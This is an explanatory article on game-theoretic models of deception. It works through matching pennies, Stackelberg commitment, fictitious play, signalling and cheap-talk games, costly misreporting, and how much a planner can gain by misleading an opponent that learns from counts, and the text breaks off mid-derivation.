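# Game-theoretic models of deception between learning agents

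## What does it mean to deceive a player in a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. It includes deception because a participant can often do better when someone else expects the wrong thing. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, give the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until an opponent agrees to play for money and then plays well. Davis's survey *Deception in Game Theory* (2016) has examples ranging from the Trojan horse to computer networks, where defenders plant false machines to draw attackers away from the real ones. Game theorists model such cases as players with payoffs so that they can calculate which misleading course of action is best, how much the deceiver gains and against whom it works.

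### Matching pennies

A very small game called matching pennies can illustrate most of the basic ideas. Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. One player, the Guesser, wins a penny if the coins match, and the other, the Hider, wins a penny if they differ. Heads and tails are the players' *actions*, and a player's *payoff* is what it receives for a given pair of actions. The table lists the Hider's payoff first.

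| | Guesser: heads | Guesser: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Hider: heads** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Hider: tails** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so this is a *zero-sum* game, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a *general-sum* game, the payoffs need not add up to zero, and the players may share some interests. Ahmadi and colleagues turn matching pennies into a general-sum game by giving the Guesser a third action, which is in effect to sit the round out. The Guesser then gets a tiny payoff whatever the Hider does, and the Hider gets zero.

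Matching pennies is also well suited to deception. According to Davis, the roboticists Wagner and Arkin proposed that deception suits games in which each player's payoff depends heavily on what the other does and the players' interests conflict. If their interests agreed, an honest signal would work just as well.

A *best response* is an action that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the opponent is doing. If the Hider always shows heads, the Guesser's best response is to guess heads. The Hider's best response to that is to show tails, which the Guesser should answer by guessing tails. This cycle continues indefinitely, so no pair of fixed actions is stable.

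Players get out of the circle with a *mixed strategy*, choosing their actions at random with set probabilities. Suppose the Hider shows heads with probability $p$. The Guesser then expects $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ from guessing heads and $1 - 2p$ from guessing tails. Heads is the best response if $p$ is above one half, and tails is if $p$ is below. At exactly one half, both guesses have an expected payoff of zero, so the Guesser can't do better by choosing one over the other. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. When both players choose heads with probability one half, neither gains by changing its own strategy alone. Such a set of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, after John Nash, who proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many actions has at least one.

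At a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies, so no player is acting on a mistaken belief about them. According to the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, an outcome away from equilibrium requires that some player either chooses badly or misperceives the situation. A deceiver tries to cause that misperception.

### Announcing a strategy first

Measuring what deception is worth requires knowing what a player could have earned openly. The usual benchmark comes from Stackelberg games, in which one player, the leader, announces a strategy and the other, the follower, best-responds to it. The announcement must be binding; *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states that the leader cannot backtrack. The leader may announce probabilities over actions instead of a single action, and keep the result of the random draw private. The most a leader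 can earn this way is the *Stackelberg value* of the game.

In matching pennies, the Hider's best announcement is a fair coin flip, which gives an average payoff of zero, the same as the Nash equilibrium. A Hider who announces "always heads" loses a penny every round. If the Hider announces heads with probability 0.6, the Guesser always guesses heads and the Hider loses 0.2 pennies a round on average.

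In general-sum games an announcement can be worth a good deal more than that. Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework*, work through this example, in which the leader chooses the row:

| | L | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| **D** | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

The Nash equilibrium is U against L, and the leader gets 6. If the leader announces D, the follower plays R and the leader gets 7. The leader would prefer the 15 in the middle of the bottom row, but a follower who is sure of D prefers R (9) to B (8). So the leader plays U with a small probability. If that probability is $p$, the follower expects $1 + 9p$ from L, $8 - p$ from B and $9 - 7p$ from R, and B is a best response whenever $p$ lies between 1/6 and 7/10. The leader's payoff against B is $15 - 5p$, so it wants $p$ as small as possible, and at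 $p = 1/6$ it earns about 14.17.

At exactly 1/6 the follower is indifferent between B and R. Theorists usually assume that it then picks the action the leader prefers, and they call the result a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, which is the most widely used solution for such games according to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023). (A warning about words: Vundurthy and colleagues keep the name Stackelberg for the announcement of a single action, and so they describe 14.17 as better than the Stackelberg payoff of 7. In the wider usage, where the leader may announce probabilities, 14.17 *is* the Stackelberg value.)

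### Learning from past play

So far the players have met once. In a *repeated game* the same players go through the same small game many times, see what happened in earlier rounds and care about the total. Two players who toss fair coins in every round of matching pennies give each other nothing to learn. People are not that good at tossing coins in their heads. Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011), in *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, paired students at New York University for 24 rounds and told one of each pair that it was the "misleader" and the other that it was the "guesser". Theory gives each side half the rounds. The guessers won about 53% and finished ahead in 28 of the 55 pairs, against 16 for the misleaders. One explanation that Eliaz and Rubinstein offer is that the misleaders, trying to look random, produced patterns that the guessers partly picked up. (Another is that matching is simply an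 easier task than mismatching.)

A player who hopes to profit from such patterns needs a *learning rule*, which is a fixed procedure that turns the player's past observations into its next action. Many learning rules contain a model of the opponent, which Albrecht and Stone (2018) define in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* as a function from the observed history to a prediction.

The classic example is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. The player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and best-responds. In matching pennies the Guesser's estimate is

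$$\hat{p}(\text{heads}) = \frac{\text{number of heads so far}}{\text{number of rounds so far}}$$

and the Guesser plays heads if this is above one half, tails if it is below. As Berger describes the process, each player believes that the opponent is using a stationary mixed strategy, one that never changes. The play is "fictitious", in the explanation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), because the opponents are in fact adapting the whole time. Ahmadi and colleagues study essentially the same procedure under its machine-learning name, empirical risk minimization: choose whatever would have earned the most against the opponent's actions up to now. They call any player whose next move depends only on such tallies a *count-based learner*.

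Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if both players in a zero-sum game use fictitious play, their estimates converge to a Nash equilibrium. But Vundurthy and colleagues point out that almost all the convergence results assume that every player follows the rule, which is a strong assumption when players have opposed interests.

Suppose the Guesser in matching pennies follows it and the Hider does not. The Guesser plays heads when the count is tied.

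| Round | Heads and tails so far | Guesser's estimate of heads | Guesser plays | Hider plays | Hider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | none | heads | tails | +1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 | tails | heads | +1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | heads | tails | +1 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 1/3 | tails | heads | +1 |

The Hider can keep winning every round this way indefinitely, even though the game's Stackelberg value is zero, and it only needs to know the Guesser's rule. The strategy doesn't depend much on knowing how the Guesser breaks ties. If the Guesser tosses a coin whenever the count is level, the Hider breaks even on average in the odd rounds and still wins every even round.

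The Guesser's mistake is to treat the next coin as a fresh draw from its tally. The tally is accurate, since over time the Hider does show heads half the time. But before round 4 the Guesser puts the chance of tails at two thirds, when the Hider is certain to show heads.

In the 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a machine at Bell Labs that played matching pennies against people. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* lists the eight situations it distinguished, based on whether the person won or lost two rounds ago, then switched or stayed, and then won or lost the next round. For each situation, the machine tracked what the person tended to do next. The science writer William Poundstone, in Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), recounts that of those who tried, only Shannon could beat it. He ran the machine's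 procedure in his head, worked out its next prediction, and did the opposite.

### From false belief to wrong forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional philosophical definition: to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. An attempt that nobody falls for does not count. Unlike lying, deception requires no statement. In Kant's example, someone packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Some philosophers add that the false belief must rest on evidence the deceiver produced for the purpose, so drugging somebody into believing in vampires would not be deception. Both versions suit players who never speak and who know each other only by their moves. The Hider's earlier coins serve as misleading evidence for the Guesser, as the packed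 bag does for the thief.

Belief and intention fit less easily, and game theorists replace both with things they can calculate. In Ahmadi and colleagues' model, the belief is a forecast of the deceiver's future play based on its past play, and it is false if the deceiver is going to act differently. Other models treat the belief as an estimate of the deceiver's payoffs. The deceiver acts as if it had preferences it doesn't have, so the target forms an estimate that differs from what the deceiver wants and works out a strategy against those false preferences. A tally of past actions is admittedly a limited kind of belief, since it includes nothing about what the deceiver knows.

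In the game, payoff maximisation takes the place of intention. The Hider looks for the sequence of coins with the highest payoff, and the Guesser ends up with wrong forecasts because they raise the Hider's payoff. The Hider does not need a separate aim that the Guesser be mistaken. Some philosophers allow that people can deceive inadvertently, while many others hold that deceiving is always intentional and use "mislead" for the wider class of cases. Someone who applies the second view strictly could say that the Hider only misleads.

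The replacement also makes gain central to deception, which the philosophical definition does not. On the traditional account, telling a dying person something false but comforting is deception whether or not the speaker gains. Davis, by contrast, defines deception as deliberate activity that misleads others into actions that benefit the deceiver, and most game-theoretic work uses a similar notion. The *deceiver* is therefore the player who acts so that another player, the *target*, forms a false expectation or belief, and who gains from it.

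### Deception and unpredictability

A Hider who tosses a fair coin also keeps the Guesser from knowing what comes next. Ahmadi and colleagues don't call this deception, because they count play as non-deceptive if it follows a fixed mixed strategy that everybody knows. They measure deception by how much more a player earns than the best such strategy would, a surplus they call the *deception bonus*. A simple test of the difference is whether the Hider's plan still works once it is published. A plan to toss a fair coin does, because the Guesser already had the odds right, but publishing the plan "tails, heads, tails, heads" would let the Guesser predict every move.

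By the same test, steering a learner does not always deceive it. In the two-by-three game above, Vundurthy and colleagues have the row player announce nothing and repeat the sequence U, D, D, D, D, D against an opponent who uses fictitious play. In their version, the opponent moves second and includes the latest action in its count. The opponent plays L once, in response to the opening U. After that, the share of U stays in the range where B is the best response, and the row player's average payoff approaches 14.17. This is more than twice the Nash payoff, but an honest announcement would have earned the same amount, and the opponent's estimate of how often U comes up is correct in the long run.

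Ahmadi and colleagues note that earlier work often models deception differently, as randomisation. Their example is the bluff in a three-card poker game that Harold Kuhn solved in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. Each of two players puts in one unit and receives one card from a pack numbered 1, 2 and 3. They may then bet one more unit or pass, and the higher card wins unless somebody folds. The second player has only one optimal strategy, which includes, after a pass, always betting with a 3 and betting one time in three with a 1, the worst card.

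There is a good case for calling the bluff deception. A bet suggests a good card, and a first player who holds the 2 and folds to a 1 has given up a winning hand. The bluffer also hides a fact that is already settled, whereas the coin in matching pennies hides only a future move. But the first player can still judge the odds correctly. When it holds the 2, the second player is equally likely to hold the 3 or the 1 before the bet. The second player always bets with the 3 and bets a third of the time with the 1, so after a bet the chance of a 3 is three quarters. Calling then yields $\tfrac{1}{4}(2) - \tfrac{3}{4}(2) = -1$ on average, and folding also loses 1. The first player may be wrong about a particular hand, but it knows how often such hands occur, is indifferent between calling and folding, and would learn nothing from seeing the second player's strategy.

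A player can bluff without randomising. Norman explains in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that in the older poker model of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the first player bets with high and low hands and checks with those in between. The bets with low hands are bluffs, and they involve no randomness. Norman shows that this equilibrium disappears once the first player can choose among many bet sizes, while a solution with randomised bluffs survives, so the association between bluffing and randomising is not accidental. But defining deception as randomisation would exclude the von Neumann and Morgenstern bluff, as well as the Hider who beats fictitious play with a deterministic sequence.

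## Can a player who reasons perfectly be deceived?

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, holds that a player who reasons perfectly can be deceived, because it can know how often others mislead it without knowing when they do. Sobel quotes and disagrees with Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who take deception to mean exploiting false beliefs and think that such beliefs cannot occur in a traditional equilibrium. In any equilibrium between players who update their beliefs correctly, the target knows how often the deceiver misleads and allows for it, but can still make a losing choice. In Kuhn's poker game, for example, the first player can judge the odds exactly right and still fold a winning hand.

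### Signalling games

Economists usually study this problem with a *signalling game*, which has a sender and a receiver. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, describe it in three steps. First, chance draws a *state*, such as a poker hand. Both players know the probabilities, but only the sender sees the result. Then the sender sends a message, which can be anything the receiver can observe, including a bet or the outward look of a machine. Finally, the receiver sees the message and chooses an action. A sender who misleads for gain is the deceiver, and the receiver is the target.

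The usual solution is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. It consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for the receiver after each message, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. In every state, the sender's message is a best response to the receiver's strategy.
2. After every message, the receiver's action has the highest expected payoff given its belief about the state.
3. That belief follows from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule.

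Write $P(\theta)$ for the probability of state $\theta$ and $\sigma(m \mid \theta)$ for the probability that the sender sends message $m$ in that state. The third condition is then

$$\mu(\theta \mid m) = \frac{P(\theta)\,\sigma(m \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,\sigma(m \mid \theta')}$$

The numerator is how often the state is $\theta$ and the sender sends the message, and the denominator is how often the sender sends the message in any state. If the sender's strategy never produces the message, the denominator is zero and the definition permits any belief. The belief depends on the strategy, and the strategy must be optimal given the belief, so theorists have to solve for the two together.

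In a *separating* equilibrium the sender sends a different message in each state, so the receiver learns the state. In a *pooling* equilibrium the sender sends the same message in every state, so the receiver learns nothing. The second player's strategy in Kuhn's game is *partially pooling* because he always bets with the 3 and sometimes with the 1, so a bet makes a 3 more likely but doesn't prove it.

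### Decoys in a network

Suppose a share $p$ of the machines in a network are decoys. An attacker gains 10 from breaking into a real machine and loses 20 on a decoy. The defender wants attackers to hit the decoys and leave the real machines alone. It could label each decoy in a way attackers could verify, but instead it makes every machine look like an ordinary server.

Since all machines look the same, the attacker's belief that a given machine is a decoy stays at $p$ by Bayes' rule. An attack is worth $10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p$ on average, so the attacker attacks only if $p$ is below 1/3. The defender has no reason to change its strategy either, since a labelled decoy would attract nobody, so this is a pooling equilibrium.

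| Share of decoys | Attacker's choice | Average payoff per machine | Payoff if decoys had labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | attack | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.2 | attack | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.4 | stay away | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | stay away | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The attacker is right about the share of decoys in every row, but it still makes mistakes about individual machines. When $p$ is 0.2, it gives each decoy an 80% chance of being real, attacks it and loses 20. When $p$ is 0.4, it passes over the real machines and misses a gain of 10 on each. The loss, including missed gains, is largest when exactly a third of the machines are decoys, at about 6.7 per machine.

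The attacker already uses everything it can see, so more evidence would help it but more careful reasoning would not. Zhang and colleagues describe an extended game with a detector that neither player controls, which raises an alarm more often when the sender's message is false. Suppose that $p$ is 0.2 and that the alarm goes off for 60% of decoys and 10% of real machines. A machine that sets off the alarm is then a decoy with probability 0.6, and one that doesn't is a decoy with probability 0.1. The attacker hits only the machines that don't set off the alarm and earns 5.6 per machine on average, up from 4 but still short of 8.

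### Sobel's definitions

This isn't deception by the test of whether a plan still works after it is made public. The defender could announce that one machine in five is a decoy, and the attacker would do exactly what it did before.

Sobel compares the receiver's belief with what the sender could have led it to believe. A message is *deceptive* in a given state if some other available message would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Formally, message $m$ is deceptive in state $\theta$ if there is a message $n$, after which the receiver still thinks $\theta$ possible, such that

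$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = q\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-q)\,\rho$$

where $q$ is less than 1 and $\rho$ is a belief that rules $\theta$ out. In other words, the belief after $m$ is the belief after $n$ diluted with something completely wrong. For a hidden decoy, $n$ is the label, which would have made the attacker certain. Without the label, the attacker's belief is 20% the truth and 80% the false belief that the machine is real, so hiding the decoy is deceptive. Kuhn's bluff is deceptive too. After a bet, the first player with the 2 gives the 1 a probability of only a quarter, and a pass would have given it away.

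Sobel distinguishes deception from lying and damage, which often accompany it. A *lie* is a message whose accepted meaning is false, whatever the receiver concludes from it. A seller's inflated claims are lies, but they deceive nobody if buyers discount them by the right amount. A truthful statement can also deceive if the receiver draws the wrong inference from it. A message does *damage* if another message would have led the receiver to an action with a higher payoff. Deception can occur without damage and, as in the traditional philosophical definition, without gain for the deceiver.

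Sobel's definition depends heavily on which other messages were available. Suppose the defender could just as well put the labels on real machines, so the labels prove nothing and attackers ignore them. The attacker's belief is now $p$ whatever the defender does, and by Sobel's definition a receiver who ignores all messages cannot be deceived by any of them. Yet the attacker hits the same decoys and loses the same amount. Sobel accepts this consequence because the sender isn't responsible for a mistake that none of its messages could have corrected. This is reasonable when the sender merely reports a state drawn by chance, but less so in a network, where the defender placed the decoys.

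### Cheap talk

Most statements, unlike verifiable labels, prove nothing, and making them doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff. Economists call them *cheap talk*. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much a sender can convey this way when its interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. Crawford (2019) summarises the result in *Deceived while Rational*. In every equilibrium, the sender divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true state.

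Suppose the state $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to $\theta$, the sender wants the action to be $\theta + b$, and each loses the square of the distance from its ideal. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add $b$ to each of them, so exact reports aren't credible. A vaguer message can be. Say the sender reports only "low" or "high", with the boundary at $c$. The receiver then picks the middle of the interval, $c/2$ or $(1+c)/2$. A sender exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two, which requires its ideal action $c + b$ to lie halfway between them, so

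$$c = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With $b = 1/8$, the boundary is at 1/4 and the receiver's actions are 1/8 and 5/8. If $b$ is 1/4 or more, no boundary exists, and the only equilibrium is "babbling", in which the messages carry no information. Smaller values of $b$ allow finer divisions.

Now let the state be 0.3. The sender truthfully reports "high" and the receiver chooses 0.625, which is 0.325 too much. If the sender had falsely reported "low", the receiver would have chosen 0.125 and missed by only 0.175. The true message leaves the receiver worse off than the false one would have, but it isn't deceptive in Sobel's sense, because "low" would have made the receiver rule out the true state. The receiver can foresee such cases and still does better by listening, with an average squared error of about 0.036, compared with 0.083 if it ignores the sender.

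### When false reports cost something

Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, keep this conflict of interest and add a price for misreporting. One of their examples is an attacker who feeds a drone false GPS signals. The deceiver knows the true position $\theta$ and sends a report $r$, and the target chooses the position $a$ that it will act on. Both want to keep their costs low:

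$$C_{\text{deceiver}} = \big(a - (\theta + b)\big)^2 + k\,(r - \theta)^2, \qquad C_{\text{target}} = (a - \theta)^2$$

Here $b$ is again the conflict of interest, and $k$ is the size of the penalty for departing from the truth. The target is *undeceivable* over a range of states if it chooses $a = \theta$ in every state in that range, and *deceivable* if it learns only that the state is somewhere in the range.

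In the undeceivable range the deceiver exaggerates, but by an amount that the target can work out. Suppose the target correctly infers each state from its report. A deceiver who pretends that the state is slightly higher gets an action closer to the one it wants, at a marginal gain of $2b$, and pays $2k(r-\theta)$ for each unit that it adds to the report. The temptation disappears only if the equilibrium report rises with the state at the rate

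$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \frac{b}{k\,(r - \theta)}$$

So every report above the lowest state is false, and the target is never wrong. Such a scheme needs room for exaggeration, though, and the room runs out. With states between 0 and 1, the report reaches its maximum of 1 at the cut-off

$$\hat\theta = 1 - \frac{b}{k}\left(1 - e^{-k/b}\right)$$

For $b = 1/8$ and $k = 0.1$, the cut-off is 0.3117. The deceiver reports 1 in every state above it, so the target can't tell those states apart. This pooling may begin below the cut-off, at a state where the deceiver is indifferent between its own report and the top one. With the same $b$, the cut-off falls to 0.06 if $k$ is 1/64 and rises to about 0.88 if $k$ is 1. Deceiving the target therefore requires a high enough state. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of $k$ to $b$, but the state at which pooling begins also depends on their sizes. The cut-off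 stays below 1 as long as there is any conflict of interest, so no finite cost of misreporting protects the target in every state.

In the example with $k = 1/64$, the deceiver reports 1 in every state, but it can still use two different messages that carry this report, one for states below 1/4 and the other for states above. This is the same division as in cheap talk. Zhang and Zhu then let the target investigate which half of the interval the state is in. With evidence that is right 90% of the time, the target's expected loss falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

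However, it takes little for a target to count as "deceivable." A target in the pooling range knows exactly which interval it faces and chooses the best action for that interval. It lacks information, but the evidence contradicts none of its beliefs.

### Intentions and naive opponents

Players can also misrepresent what they are going to do. Crawford's example is the D-Day landings. The Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, the Germans overdefended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Equilibrium theory has trouble explaining this. If the players' interests are opposed, a receiver who learns anything about the sender's plans from a message uses it to do better, and the sender does worse. The sender would therefore prefer to convey nothing, and in any equilibrium the receiver ignores the message. Another puzzle is why the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and attack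 Calais, the more valuable target.

In a 2003 model, Crawford assumes that some players follow rules of thumb. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe it. Players at each higher level best-respond to the level below. "Sophisticated" players know how common each kind is and play an equilibrium that takes all of them into account. If Sophisticated players are common, messages are worthless, as before. If they are rare, Sophisticated senders send whichever message fools the most common kind of naive receiver and then attack the less valuable target, in this case Normandy.

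Sophisticated receivers can be deceived too. They best-respond to the whole population of senders, most of whom follow rules of thumb, and this can be the wrong response to a sender who doesn't. Like the attacker in the network, they know the mix of opponents but misjudge the one they face.

The message can deceive even if it is true. In a Chinese novel that Crawford cites, a general lights campfires on the road where he is waiting in ambush. His fleeing enemy takes that road because he assumes the fires are a trick to scare him off it.

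Experiments suggest that people give messages too much credit. In one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, which Crawford discusses, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who tried to match the true one. When the sender wanted the receiver's choice to be two higher than the truth, the only equilibria were babbling ones, so the receiver should have ignored the report and always chosen 3. Senders exaggerated, but their reports still rose with the true number, and receivers chose numbers that were too high. Rules of thumb that start from the report's literal meaning fit this pattern well. A first-level sender adds two to the truth, a first-level receiver subtracts two from the report, and a second-level sender adds four to the truth.

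### Correct averages, wrong inferences

Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, object that in Crawford's model the only players who draw inferences are fully rational, and that such players never earn less on average than they could guarantee themselves. In their own model, the deceived player does earn less than that. It updates by Bayes' rule, using information that is correct but coarse. They compare this player to the young goats in the Grimms' tale, who know that a wolf has a rough voice and black feet. The rule is generally sound, but the goats tell the wolf at the door what they are checking for, and it comes back with a soft voice and a white paw.

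Their main example is a zero-sum game that two players, Row and Column, play twice. The table lists Row's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 5, −5 | 3, −3 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 7, −7 |
| **B** | 5.5, −5.5 | 0, 0 |

Two fully rational players would mix in both rounds, Row between U and D and Column between L and R. Row would earn 70/9, or about 7.8, over the two rounds.

Now suppose that Row is equally likely to be one of two types. A Rational Row understands Column's strategy completely. A Coarse Row knows only how often Column plays each action over the two rounds combined. Column is coarse as well. It knows how often each type of Row plays each action but not in which round, as if it had learned from undated records of many past games. Column knows the correct payoffs, unlike players who believe they are in different games.

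In the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel describe, the Coarse Row plays U twice and the Rational Row plays U and then D. Column plays L first, then R if it has seen U and L if it has seen anything else. Column's records are accurate: the Coarse type always plays U, and the Rational type plays U half the time. So when Column sees U in the first round, it calculates

$$P(\text{Coarse} \mid U) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac{2}{3}$$

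After seeing U, Column should still assign each type a probability of 1/2, because both types always open with U. But Column assumes that the Rational type plays U half the time in each round, so it raises the probability of the other type to 2/3. It now expects U in the second round with probability $\tfrac23 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac56$. Column therefore expects to lose about 4.2 if it plays L and about 3.7 if it plays R, so it plays R. The Rational Row plays D and gets 7.

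The Rational Row earns 12 in total and the Coarse Row earns 8. Column loses 10 on average, although it could have held its loss to 7.8 by mixing as in the ordinary equilibrium. To deceive Column, the Rational Row gives up 0.5 in the first round, since against L it earns 5 from U and could have earned 5.5 from B. But if it had played B, Column would have recognised the Rational Row and played L again, limiting its total to at most 11.

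A Column with dated records would not be deceived. It would still think both types equally likely after U and would play L in the second round, so a Rational Row who played D would get nothing. Sobel classifies the Rational Row's opening move as deceptive, damaging and a *bluff*, which is a deceptive move that the player would not have made if the opponent had known the truth.

Ettinger and Jehiel connect Column's mistake with what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and neglect the situation. The published version of their paper, *A Theory of Deception* (2010), applies the idea to bargaining. The result depends on how the target groups situations, which the theory takes as given. Jehiel's *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (2026) still lists explaining where the groupings come from as a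 possible next step. A target that follows a fixed learning rule needs no such explanation, because the rule determines the grouping. Fictitious play, for instance, puts every round into a single tally.

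## How much can a player gain by misleading an opponent who learns from past play?

A deceiver who knows that its target uses fictitious play can work out in advance how the target will respond to any sequence of actions, so finding the best sequence is a planning problem. Paulson and Griffin (2016) presented work on this problem at a control-engineering conference in *Deriving an optimally deceptive policy in two-player iterated games*, and ten years later Ahmadi and colleagues studied it for count-based learners in general.

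The rule that Ahmadi and colleagues study most closely is fictitious play, which picks the action with the best record so far. If the deceiver has played action $a_i$ a total of $c_i$ times, and $u(a_i, b)$ is the target's payoff from answering $a_i$ with $b$, then

$$\text{score}(b) = \sum_i c_i \, u(a_i, b)$$

and the target plays the action with the highest score. If several actions tie, it takes whichever comes first in a fixed order.

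Over $T$ rounds, the deception bonus against such a target is

$$\text{bonus} = \max_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\text{deceiver's payoff in round } t) \; - \; T \times (\text{Stackelberg value})$$

### Six points in ten rounds

In the version of matching pennies where the Guesser may sit a round out, the payoffs are as follows, with the Hider's first.

| | Guesser: heads | Guesser: tails | Guesser: sit out |
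|---|---|---|---|
| **Hider: heads** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 0, $e$ |
| **Hider: tails** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 0, $e$ |

The payoff $e$ is so small that it adds up to less than 1 over the whole game. Suppose the Hider alternates, starting with tails.

| Round | Scores of heads, tails, sitting out | Guesser plays | Hider plays | Hider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | heads | tails | +1 |
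| 2 | −1, +1, $e$ | tails | heads | +1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, $2e$ | sit out | tails | 0 |
| 4 | −1, +1, $3e$ | tails | heads | +1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, $4e$ | sit out | tails | 0 |
| 6 | −1, +1, $5e$ | tails | heads | +1 |

The last two rows then repeat. Whenever the tally is level, the Guesser sits out, so the Hider can safely show tails. This makes tails look like the better guess, and the Hider then shows heads. After ten rounds the Hider has 6 points.

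As in ordinary matching pennies, the Hider gains nothing from any announcement, because the Guesser bets on whichever side the announced coin favours and sits out if the coin is fair. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero. No other sequence earns the Hider more than 6. After the first round, the Hider wins a point only by bringing a lopsided tally back towards level, and each such round requires an earlier one that made the tally lopsided. The deception bonus over ten rounds is therefore exactly 6.

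One of the six points has little to do with deception, though. In round 1 the Guesser has no tally and plays heads only because heads comes first in its order. The definition counts everything the deceiver earns above the benchmark, including earnings that come only because the target hasn't learned anything yet.

### How large the bonus can be

Over an even number of rounds $T$, alternating earns $T/2 + 1$, so the bonus grows linearly with $T$. It can't grow faster if payoffs are bounded. With payoffs between −1 and 1, for instance, no sequence can beat an announcement by more than 2 per round.

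Without such limits, the bonus has no upper bound. Ahmadi and colleagues show this by giving the Hider a third action, called "strike" here. If the Guesser sits out when the Hider strikes, the Hider gains $B$ and the Guesser loses $B$. Otherwise, a strike gives both zero. The Hider plays tails, then heads, then strike. Heads and tails are tied before round 3, so the Guesser sits out and loses $B$. Sitting out now has such a bad record that the Guesser never does it again, and the Hider can win every remaining round by playing heads or tails. The Hider's total is $B + T - 1$, or 1,009 if $B$ is 1,000 and the game lasts ten rounds. An honest Hider would have to announce a probability of striking small enough that the Guesser still preferred to sit out, and it would earn less than 1 point over the whole game.

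This is close to the pool shark's method of a short preparation followed by one large win. But $B$ in the payoff table sets the size of the bonus here, so the bonus reflects the stakes. The gain of half a point per round in the simpler game is better evidence of how badly the learning rule can fail.

The bonus can also be zero:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

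The deceiver, who chooses the row, would like the 10 in the top right corner. But L is better than R for the target whatever the deceiver does, so no history of play can make R look better. The deceiver plays D and gets 1 a round, the same as it would get by announcing D.

### Why the deceiver has to plan

In the sit-out game, the Hider can get its 6 points simply by choosing a best response to the Guesser's next move in every round, as long as it chooses well when it is indifferent. This doesn't always work. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, here with numbers filled in, it fails badly:

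| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 1.001 | 100, 0 |

D gives the deceiver more points than U whatever the target does, so a deceiver who best-responds in every round always plays D. The target then always plays L, and the deceiver earns 10 points in ten rounds. If the deceiver alternates between U and D instead, it earns 500. Each time it plays U, it earns one point less than it would with D, but R then has the better record. The target therefore plays R in the next round, and the deceiver earns 100 by playing D. After that round L has a slightly better record again, and the cycle repeats.

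However, this game has almost no deception bonus, so it shows the value of planning instead. The deceiver could announce that it will play U just over half the time. R would then be the target's best response, and the deceiver would earn about 499.75 on average over ten rounds.

The bonus can also be negative. In a one-round game, the target plays L because L comes first, so the deceiver can get at most 1. With an announcement, it would have got almost 50. In this theory, players believe an announcement at once, but a learner has to see evidence first.

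The deceiver's best plan may also be very long. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which the deceiver gets a positive payoff only when both players choose an action called Done, and the target chooses Done only if the scores of all its other actions are exactly zero. Each of the deceiver's other actions changes these scores by a different prime number. With the primes 2 and 3, the deceiver has to play one action three times and the other twice before the scores cancel, so the payoff comes in round 6. With four actions and the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, it takes 12,901 rounds, and no short cycle of actions earns the deceiver anything.

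### Computing the best sequence

A deceiver with two actions has 1,024 sequences of actions over ten rounds, and one with three actions has about 847 billion over 25 rounds. Most of these differ only in the order of the actions, which a count-based learner ignores, so the deceiver can group them by their tallies. With three actions and up to 25 rounds, there are only 3,276 tallies.

The method is *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem by solving its smaller parts first and storing the answers. Let $V(c_1, \dots, c_k)$ be the most that the deceiver can have earned by the time it has played each action $a_i$ exactly $c_i$ times. Its latest action was one of those in the tally, so

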